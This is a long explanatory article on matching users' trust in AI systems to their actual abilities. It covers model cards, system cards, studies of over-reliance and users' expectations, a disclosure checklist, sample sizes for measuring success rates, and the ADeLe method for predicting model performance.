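# Telling users what an AI system does well and badly: capability profiles, system cards and their effect on reliance

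## What matching trust to ability means, and what the cards are

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to draft letters, write software and look up symptoms, and a system that does one of these jobs well may do another badly. A chatbot can summarise a contract correctly and then add up the amounts in it wrongly, in the same fluent tone. For each task, the user must therefore decide whether to accept the output, check it, or do the work without the system.

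Developers publish several kinds of text that bear on this decision. A disclaimer is a one-line warning that the system can make mistakes. A model card is a structured document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a report released with a model or product that covers its capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Research on how people decide when to rely on a machine is older than these cards, and much of it comes from cockpits, ships' bridges and factory control rooms.

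### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of the vocabulary goes back to *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by John Lee and Katrina See of the University of Iowa. It defined trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting an output or handing over a task. Lee and See placed trust and reliance in a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an autopilot but lack the time to engage it. A survey in which users report more or less trust therefore does not by itself show that they act differently.

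Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. In Lee and See's example, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Under-reliance means rejecting or not using a correct output that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit. Lee and See call these failures misuse and disuse, but writers on AI now mostly use "misuse" to mean deliberate harm. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Measuring it requires separate counts for right and wrong outputs, because a user who accepts everything will accept every right output but never catch a wrong one.

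Trust calibration means matching a user's trust to what the system can do on the task at hand, which can mean raising or lowering it. Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers is to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) applied the same rule when they chose studies for their survey of the field, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. They excluded studies that only compared users' trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is good without knowing how capable the system is.

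General wariness does not look like an obvious cure either. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. This is a single, surprising result, but it fits other findings that trusting people are often better judges of whom to trust.

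Two more terms from Lee and See matter to writers and readers of disclosures. Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in ability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A person with low functional specificity applies one opinion of the system to everything it does. In studies of simulated plants, however, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. Prior knowledge also helps. Pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft paths was only partly reliable divided their attention sensibly between the prediction and the raw data. Both findings are encouraging for disclosure, but those operators faced separate devices with visible boundaries, whereas a chatbot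 offers a single text box for every task.

"Calibration" has another meaning in AI that is easy to confuse with trust calibration. Model confidence is the system's own stated or computed probability that an output is right, and engineers call it calibrated when it matches how often such outputs are right. If a system attaches 90% confidence to each of a hundred answers and only sixty are right, its confidence is badly calibrated. But a user who has learned this, and expects about 60% of such answers to be right, has well-calibrated trust. Accurate model confidence does not help a user who never sees it or ignores it.

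### Why one overall score does not help

Suppose a clerk handles customers' complaints. Half the tasks are sorting complaints by subject, and half are working out the refund due. Working alone, the clerk gets 70% of each kind right. The clerk's AI system gets 90% right on sorting and 50% on refunds, so its overall score is also 70%. The table gives the results for 200 tasks, 100 of each kind, under four policies.

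| The clerk relies on the system for | Tasks right, of 200 | Right outputs accepted, of 140 | Wrong outputs rejected, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 140 (70%) | 140 | 0 |
| nothing | 140 (70%) | 0 | 60 |
| sorting only | 160 (80%) | 90 | 50 |
| refunds only | 120 (60%) | 50 | 10 |

Always relying on the system and never relying on it both score 70%. Relying on it only for sorting scores 80%, with no improvement in the system or the clerk. A clerk who knew only the overall score could not have found that policy, because the system and the clerk both score 70% overall, which gives no reason to prefer either. A clerk who assumed that a computer must be good at arithmetic would have relied on it only for refunds and dropped to 60%. The clerk needs a capability profile, a statement of how well the system does on each of several kinds of task.

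The right policy also depends on the user. If all mistakes are equally serious and time does not matter, a novice who gets 40% right on both tasks should rely on the system for both, and an expert who gets 95% right should rely on it for neither. Users therefore need to compare the system's profile with their view of their own skill, which can also be wrong. Lee and See report that operators with high self-confidence and low trust in automation tend to prefer manual control. They also cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid that was designed to perform exactly as well as they did.

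There is a limit to what a profile can do. Even under the best policy in the table, the clerk accepts ten wrong sortings and doesn't use the system's fifty correct answers on refunds. If the clerk's errors and the system's errors are independent, at least one of the two is right on 91% of tasks (97% of the sorting, 85% of the refunds). To get from 80% to 91%, the clerk would need to tell good outputs from bad within one kind of task, by checking them or by using an accurate model confidence. The example leaves out checking, which is often sensible but takes time. A profile can help here too, by showing the clerk that the time is better spent checking refunds.

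### Model cards

The first of the documents was the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), a group mostly at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019. Every released model would come with a card of one to two pages. Its nine sections cover basic details such as maker and version, intended use, factors that may change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats with recommendations.

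For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, the sections on intended use and results matter most. The intended-use section includes uses that are out of scope, an idea that Mitchell and colleagues took from warning labels on food and toys. One of their sample cards, for instance, rules out texts below a certain length. The results section breaks performance down by group of people, by instrument (such as camera type), by environment (such as lighting), and by combinations of these, with confidence intervals where possible. In their sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs, the share of mistakes among faces labelled as smiling was much higher for older men than for other groups. An overall error rate would not have shown this, just as the clerk's 70% did not show the refunds.

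The breakdown is by people and conditions because each of the example models had a single job. A general-purpose language model does many kinds of task, so its user needs a breakdown by task. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting test results, makes the related criticism that the original guidance for model cards predates general-purpose AI and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations.

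Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged two other weaknesses. Cards must be updated as models change. Their second example card, for a model that scores how toxic a comment is, showed that the first version had performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and that the fifth performed more evenly, so the old card would have misled readers about the newer version. They also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writer, and that standards strict enough to prevent misleading cards were unlikely in the near term. They recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing alongside cards.

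### System cards

Meta introduced system cards in February 2022 for a different reason. Its products combine many models with ordinary software and human reviewers. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that the same image classifier may flag harmful posts in one place and recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier alone leaves out most of what happens to the user. The accompanying paper by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, describes the format, which consists of an overview page with a diagram of the components and links to the model cards, and a step-by-step demonstration with an example input that the reader may be able to change. The pilot card covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. Meta later released 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram, meant for both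 experts and non-experts.

OpenAI adopted the name "system card" in the same period, but its cards record what could go wrong and what the company did about it, whereas Meta's pilot explained to people why they saw what they saw. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to an earlier card for DALL·E 2, the image generator that the company began to preview in April 2022. In a footnote to the *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, OpenAI names model cards and system cards as its inspiration and explains that the analysis often covers the whole system, including use policies, access controls and monitoring. The card focuses on safety, and OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to probe the model for risks such as harmful advice, bias and insecure code.

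In the technical report that includes the GPT-4 card, OpenAI (2023) lists over-reliance among those risks, alongside bias and disinformation, and advises care with the model's outputs where reliability is important. This advice is sound, but it would not help the clerk choose between sorting and refunds.

In principle, a model card describes one model wherever it is used, and a system card describes the model together with its filters, interface, rules of use and human oversight. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the software company Red Hat, compares the model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to move. The distinction matters because people use the whole system, and the same model may do better or worse at a task depending on the tools and data that a product gives it. In practice, companies use the labels loosely. According to the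 same paper, OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their leading models, Google prefers model cards, and Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose. A document's title is therefore a poor indication of its contents. The documents have also grown, from Mitchell's two pages to reports many times as long.

### Who reads the cards, and what they have to decide

A lay user with a question about, say, a rash or a tenancy agreement has to decide whether to act now on a particular answer, often with no independent way to check it. Professional users such as lawyers, doctors and programmers can usually check an answer, and they are responsible for the result. They have to decide which parts of their work to hand over and how much of the output to verify. Since they are often highly skilled, the system must meet a higher standard before they benefit from relying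 on it.

An integrator is an organisation that builds a model into its own product or work process. It decides once, on behalf of many people, whether to adopt the model, which functions to use it for, and where a person must approve the output. Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that known limitations are the most useful part of a card for this reader, because each one points to a control that the integrator can add. A regulator decides whether a developer has met its obligations and whether to intervene. A safety researcher decides whether the developer's evidence supports its claims about dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and what to test next.

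One document can hardly serve all readers. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) give the example of the technical reports on GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, which are valuable to researchers but which readers without technical training may not be able to understand. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists, as one of the gaps in earlier formats, that they do not adapt their presentation to the reader.

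The person using the system has had an uncertain place in these designs from the start. Mitchell and colleagues wrote of informing users about what a model can and cannot do, but they listed seven kinds of reader: practitioners, model developers, software developers, policymakers, organisations, individuals who know machine learning, and people whom a model's results affect. Someone weighing up a single answer is not clearly any of these. Procope and colleagues planned for end users, but expected them to care chiefly about which of their data the system uses and how to opt out. Neither group was considering the clerk's problem, though few members of the public were giving such tasks to a general-purpose system at the time.

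There is little evidence that the documents work, even for their intended readers. Winecoff and Bogen examined 37 proposed frameworks for documenting AI and found that eight came with empirical evidence on their use. Most of the others, including model cards and Meta's system cards, had been tested only by filling in the form for an example. There are more experiments on trust calibration, but the 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed include only laboratory and online studies, with no field studies. A developer can therefore publish a complete and honest card without knowing whether it helps users accept more correct outputs and fewer incorrect ones.

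## Finding out what users wrongly expect and what they need to know

A disclosure can correct a mistaken expectation only if its writer knows what users expect. Researchers call a user's understanding of a system's strengths, weaknesses and likely errors a mental model (*Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). People mostly build these models from experience. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a small study of people new to AI agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps), users formed their ideas from the outcomes they saw rather than from clear cues in the product.

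### Measuring the gap

For each kind of task, the developer can ask users what share of outputs they expect the system to get right, run the system on a sample of such tasks, and compare the two figures. In the clerk's office described earlier, the system gets 90% right on sorting and 50% on refunds. If the clerks predict 75% and 85%, they underestimate the system by 15 points on sorting and overestimate it by 35 on refunds. If the developer had asked only about the system as a whole, the clerks would have predicted about 80% against a true 70%. A manager who responded with a general warning would then lower the clerks' trust in the sorting, where it is already too low.

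Participants lose nothing by predicting carelessly, so some researchers pay them for accurate predictions. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* describes a 2023 experiment in which participants predicted an AI agent's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions and earned more the closer their predictions were to its actual accuracy.

The clerks could correctly predict 50% accuracy for refunds and still not know which half of the outputs to reject. To measure whether users can tell right outputs from wrong ones, the developer also has to show them a mixture of both and see whether they rate the right ones higher.

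### Generalising from one answer

Nobody can try a chatbot on every task, so users extrapolate from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants read a question and estimated the probability that a language model would answer it correctly. They then saw a model's response to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, which range from school mathematics and law to logic puzzles. The researchers did not name a model, so the estimates concern language models in general.

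In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most estimates did not change, because people infer nothing about arithmetic, for example, from a right answer about a television comedy. The researchers therefore collected the data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and they used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 examples, with far more changes of mind than random pairs would produce.

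BERT predicted whether people would revise with an AUC of 0.81 on 492 pairs that the researchers kept for testing. A baseline that used only whether the model's response had been right reached 0.60. AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. BERT's predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

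Many of these inferences would be reasonable if they were about a person. Participants who saw a model work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Meta's Llama-2 70B got the economic question right and the arithmetic wrong. It also solved a puzzle about football players swapping positions but failed on an almost identical one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes the same problem as "potemkin understanding", a term from Mancoridis and colleagues. For example, a model may define metaphor correctly but fail to recognise metaphors in a text.

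Such failures can make a more capable model perform worse in use. A benchmark score is the average result over a fixed set of questions, Σ p(x)·t(x), where p(x) is the share of question x in the test and t(x) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In use, people choose what to ask based on what they believe about the model f, so the average becomes Σ h(x|f)·t(x), where h(x|f) is the share of question x among those they ask.

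Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. People who try the weaker model learn to use it only for arithmetic, but those who try the stronger one may conclude that it can do all mathematics. With 100 questions of each type, users then get 100 right answers and no wrong ones from the weaker model, and 200 right and 100 wrong from the stronger, so accuracy in use falls from 100% to 67%. Users of the stronger model still get 100 more right answers, so they are worse off only if a wrong answer harms them more than a right one helps.

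The researchers prove that some pattern of use can always reverse the ranking in this way, provided neither model is perfect or useless. The proof does not show that real users follow such a pattern. To find out, they had BERT estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer, and compared these beliefs with the results of eight models on 500 sampled pairs of questions. If b is the believed chance that the model will be right, the score credits b when it is right and 1 − b when it is wrong, and gives wrong answers a weight of α. If a mistake does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, a user should rely on the model only when b exceeds α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% when the harm and benefit are equal and 99% when the harm is 99 times as large. The table gives four of the models.

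| Model | Score at 50% threshold | at 90% | at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold and lowest at 99%, where the small Alpaca model scored highest. The reversal is slight, because the score at 99% depends almost entirely on the questions that a model got wrong. The figures imply that people would have given every model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, and GPT-4 only about one percentage point more than Alpaca. The evidence for excessive confidence in every model is therefore stronger than the evidence that the most capable one misled people most. The beliefs are also BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing a single answer, whereas real users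 see many answers and may learn from them.

All eight models are now several generations old, and no one seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. The argument does not depend on these particular models. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues, in economic terms, that users' gains depend on whether they can find the areas where a system is reliable, as well as on its average quality.

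Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people a system for drawing diagrams and planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output, on either easier or harder diagrams. People who saw more errors used the system less. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference. That result may be specific to diagrams, but it is a reason to measure what users infer from errors rather than assume it.

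### Difficulty as a guide

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether it is safe to give a system easy jobs and watch it on the hard ones. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as rearranging a timetable. They first used a study with human participants to place the questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people whom participants would expect to fail. They then put each question to the models in 15 wordings and sorted the responses into right, wrong and avoidant (those that gave no real answer).

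On average, the models made more errors on questions that people find hard, so difficulty was a useful guide. But they made errors at almost every level of difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% right even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, although on science questions it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. The later models also avoided far fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers instead, so users lost a sign that a question was too hard for the model.

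In a second study, people judged whether the models' outputs were right. They rarely accepted wrong outputs for easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. On other questions they often accepted wrong outputs, even when they recognised the question as hard. The danger of an error therefore depends on both how often it occurs and whether the user can spot it.

The study's error rates are out of date. It left out models that reason at length or use tools such as calculators, and many current systems do both. In an online supplement, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from newer 2024 models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, but these anecdotes don't show how often such failures occur. A developer who wants to know whether a current system has a range of easy tasks it handles safely has to test that system.

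### Reading confidence from the text

Users also judge an answer by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared users' judgements with model confidence. In two experiments, 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o-mini, all old models now. The researchers calculated model confidence from the probabilities that a model assigned to possible answers, and did not show it to participants.

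Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their ratings had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for model confidence, so the models' probabilities contained useful information that was missing from the explanations.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but this may partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They covered the whole range of model confidence, which overrepresented low-confidence answers, and the two models got only 55% and 50% of the questions right. A participant with an accurate idea of how these models usually perform could therefore have overestimated their accuracy on this set.

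The second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were less confident when an explanation used phrases such as "I am not sure". They were more confident in longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, participants' judgements improved on both measures.

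However, their decisions did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, even when they recognised that the model's was doubtful.

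Telling users how confident a model is would help only as far as that confidence is accurate. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews results on factual questions and reports AUC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 across methods and models. In its example of the consequences, a model would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

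Users also cannot learn which tasks a system will manage just by asking it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated its own chances of success. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, although Anthropic's Claude models showed some improvement.

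### Misjudging one's own gain

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether professionals who use a system on their own work can judge it well. They ran the study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, lasting about two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

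The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks on which they could use AI actually took 19% longer. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%. Since the developers could have chosen not to use the tools, the result suggests that they used AI on tasks where it slowed them down and did not notice.

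The trial was small, and the interval around the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to other settings, since these developers knew their large projects unusually well. The result is also out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks that AI now likely speeds developers up and that its data may understate the effect, because between 30% and 50% of developers chose not to submit some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

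No one knows whether developers still misjudge their gains as badly. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, with a median between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. The survey did not measure how long work took, so it cannot show whose estimates were right.

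### What users ask for

Interviews reveal needs that an experimenter may not think of. For *Hello AI*, Cai and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists about what they wanted to know when first introduced to a diagnostic assistant. They held the interviews before, during and after showing the pathologists a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. This timing is worth copying, because people may not know what information they lack until they have to act on an output. For *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) put similar questions to 12 health professionals and four students. A recent interview study, *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), still lists how to report performance so that clinicians understand it as a question for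 future research.

In *Designerly Understanding*, Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues (2023) gave 23 product designers documentation for a text-summarising model and asked them to design a feature that would help people understand articles before sharing them. The designers wanted to understand the model for four purposes: to generate ideas and drop the risky ones, to adapt the design for users the model would affect differently, to explain the model to users, and to argue for users' interests within their teams. They found the documentation useful but incomplete, and Liao and colleagues recommend also letting designers query a model directly.

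Interviews can also miss needs that users don't know they have. Developers in METR's trial estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time, so they would have had little reason to ask for a comparison with unaided work. A list of what users need should therefore draw on their measured mistakes as well as their requests.

### A checklist of six items

The evidence supports six items, though none of these studies tested them as a set. The table applies them to the clerk's refunds, with some invented details. The items can serve as an outline for writing a disclosure or a checklist for judging a system card.

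| Item | What the clerk might learn about refunds |
|---|---|
| Success rate on my kind of task | The system got 50 of 100 refund cases right |
| Typical error | It leaves out the delivery charge |
| Whether the error is visible | No, the letter shows a plausible total |
| Cost of checking | Three minutes with the order record |
| Comparison with doing it myself | Clerks working alone got 70 of 100 right |
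| Version and settings covered | Version 2, with access to the price list |

The success rate has to be specific because people generalize from one task to another in ways that don't match the system's results. It should also come from tests that resemble the user's own work. Users can use the typical error to decide where to look, and the third item to judge whether looking will help. METR's trial is the main reason for including a comparison with unaided work, which should cover time as well as accuracy. The last item is needed because a new version or different tools can change all the others.

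Several of the items together determine whether checking is worthwhile. It is when (1 − p) × d × L is greater than c, where p is the success rate, d is the chance that a check finds an error, L is the time lost to an error that gets through, and c is the time a check takes. Suppose half of refunds are wrong, a wrong refund takes 20 minutes to put right later, and a three-minute check finds 90% of errors. Checking then saves an average of 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 9 minutes per case, three times as long as the check takes. For sorting, where only 10% of outputs are wrong and a mistake takes perhaps five minutes to fix, the same check would save less than half a minute. If a check found only 20% of refund errors, it would save two minutes but take three, and the clerk would do better to work out refunds without the system.

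Lay users often cannot check an answer and may take a fluent explanation as a sign that it is right. They most need to know whether errors are visible and how often the system answers that kind of question correctly. Comparing the system with the user's own ability is less useful here, because participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study did no better when they overruled the model. A comparison with a doctor or another source the user could consult instead is more relevant.

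Professionals can often do the task themselves, so they most need to know how using the system compares with working unaided and how much effort it takes to check the output. Next, they need to know the system's typical errors, so they can check the part of an output where those errors occur closely and skim the rest. A programmer who knows that a system tends to mishandle dates can test the dates first.

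An integrator first needs to know the success rate on its own mix of tasks, and which version and settings that rate applies to. In an office that handles 10,000 complaints a month, a difference of five percentage points means 500 more or fewer wrong letters. If the integrator changes the instructions or tools around the model, the developer's figures may no longer apply. The integrator also needs to know the typical errors so that it can decide where to add controls. The developer cannot know how long a check takes in a particular office or how well the clerks do without the system, so the integrator has to measure both.

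## Measuring what the system does well and badly

The first item on the checklist, the success rate on the user's own kind of task, takes the most work to fill in. Someone has to choose the task types, collect real cases, run the system on them, score the outputs, and report the success rate for each type with its uncertainty.

### Building the profile

Users should be able to recognise the task types before they hand a task over. A clerk can recognise "sorting complaints" and "working out refunds", but can't tell from a complaint whether the answer will need "multi-step reasoning". A type is worth splitting if users can tell in advance which of its tasks the system handles worse. For example, if the system handles refunds for one item well but refunds for several items badly, a single figure for all refunds misleads the clerk, as the overall 70% did.

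The cases should be a random sample of real work, such as the complaints the office received in the past three months. Invented cases tend to be too tidy. A random sample includes illegible complaints and complaints that raise two problems at once, in their usual proportions. The office should also never use these cases to improve its instructions to the system. Otherwise the system will do better on the test than on next month's complaints.

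The harness is the software, tools and settings the tester uses to run the model. It should match what users have, including the model version, the instructions, the files the model can open and how long it can reason. If users take the first answer, the test should score the first answer, not the best of five attempts.

The office should write the scoring rule before anyone sees the outputs. A refund is correct if the amount is correct, but a letter needs human judges, who should not know whether the system or a clerk wrote it. Having two people score some of the same outputs is useful because frequent disagreement means the rule is too vague. The scorers can also note what kind of error each wrong output contains, whether a clerk would have noticed it and how long the check took. These notes fill in several other items on the checklist. If clerks do the same cases unaided, the office can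 also compare their results with the system's.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the system sorts 45 of 50 complaints correctly. The observed rate is 90%, but another 50 complaints would probably have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with the result. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, suits success rates because it still works close to 0% and 100%, where the simplest formula breaks down. For an observed rate p in n trials:

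centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the centre is 0.938/1.077 = 0.871 and the half-width is 1.96 × 0.0467/1.077 = 0.085, so the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The table shows how the interval narrows as n grows if the observed rate stays at 90%.

| Result | 95% Wilson interval | Width in percentage points |
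|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% | 39 |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | 17 |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | 12 |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% | 8 |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% | 6 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 4 |

Halving the width takes roughly four times as many cases. How narrow it needs to be depends on the decision. A clerk who gets 70% of sortings right can rely on the system after 50 cases, because even the lower end of the interval is above 70%. For a colleague who gets 85% right, 50 cases leave the question open, and 200 barely settle it. (The clerks' own rates come from samples too, so it is best to give people and system the same cases and look at those where only one of them was right.)

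Verifying a high success rate takes many test cases. Fifty successes in 50 trials give a lower limit of only 93% for the success rate. To show with this method that a system is right at least 99% of the time, the tester needs about 380 cases without a failure.

A profile covering ten task types with 200 cases each requires 2,000 cases, and scoring them at three minutes per case takes 100 hours. Even then, the interval accounts only for random variation in which cases were sampled, and it assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the users' work. Fifty complaints about the same faulty kettle provide much less information than fifty unrelated ones, and running one complaint through the system fifty times shows only how the system handles that complaint.

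### Predicting success on untested tasks

An office cannot test an AI system on everything its staff may ask of it, so researchers have tried to predict results on new tasks from results on old ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt. Its method grades what each question demands, measures how much of each demand a model can handle, and compares the two to predict whether the model will succeed.

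The grading uses 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's beliefs. Five cover knowledge, such as knowledge of the natural sciences or everyday life. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A classic puzzle, in which Sally looks for a marble that Anne has moved without her knowing, may be at level 4 for understanding other people's beliefs and level 0 for working with quantities. A nineteenth value records how hard it is to guess the answer, since guessing is easier on multiple-choice questions.

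The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, because human graders would have been too slow. As a check, five people graded a sample and agreed on a joint grade for each question. GPT-4o's grades correlated with the joint grades at 0.86 on average across the scales.

The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. To measure a model's ability to meet one type of demand, they plotted its success rate at each level of that demand. At each level they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, so that a wrong answer to a hard chemistry question would not count as a failure of reading. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these points and defined the model's ability as the level at which the curve crossed 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, so it has a better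 than even chance of answering a question correctly at level 3 and a worse than even chance at level 5.

Unlike an average score, this number does not depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama got 62% of the natural science questions right. If the researchers had repeated the level 5 questions many times, its average would have fallen below 40%, but its ability score would still have been 4.3. Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the work, notes in its summary, *ADeLe*, that a model can score above 90% on an easy test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a demanding one with no change in what it can do.

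Comparing the two profiles gives a rough prediction and a reason for it. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. For more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model on each question's 19 values and whether the language model had answered it correctly. They tested it on new questions from familiar tasks, and on tasks and whole benchmarks that they had left out of its training. For comparison, they trained a small Llama model to predict success directly from the question's text.

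| Tested on | AUC with scales | Calibration error with scales | AUC of rival | Calibration error of rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new questions, familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

Using a model's average score to predict its success on each question gives an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing, because every question gets the same predicted chance of success. A calibration error of 0.04 means that predicted and actual success rates typically differ by about four percentage points.

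The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the better ones. They decline most for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. One cause is a shortage of very hard questions. The best models still often succeeded at level 5, so the data contain few failures for a predictor to learn from. Estimates of ability above level 5 also depend partly on the researchers' assumption that success drops to zero at level 20, which fixes the far end of each curve.

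The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, but the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, still presents the first version of the test collection. Microsoft's summary puts the accuracy of predictions on new tasks at about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. However, the 2025 paper reports an AUC for GPT-4o of 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones, and an AUC is not a percentage of correct predictions. *Scales++* (2025) uses the ADeLe scales to select smaller test sets, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on the scales to measure models' propensities, the ways they tend to behave.

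The method has two drawbacks for the clerk. Its questions come from text-only benchmarks, many of them exams, which are quite different from a complaint with an order record attached. Also, nobody in the office would recognise "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction" as a type of task. An integrator could make better use of the method by having software grade each incoming case and send those with a low predicted chance of success to a person. Zhou and colleagues suggest such uses, but their results don't show how well this would work in an office.

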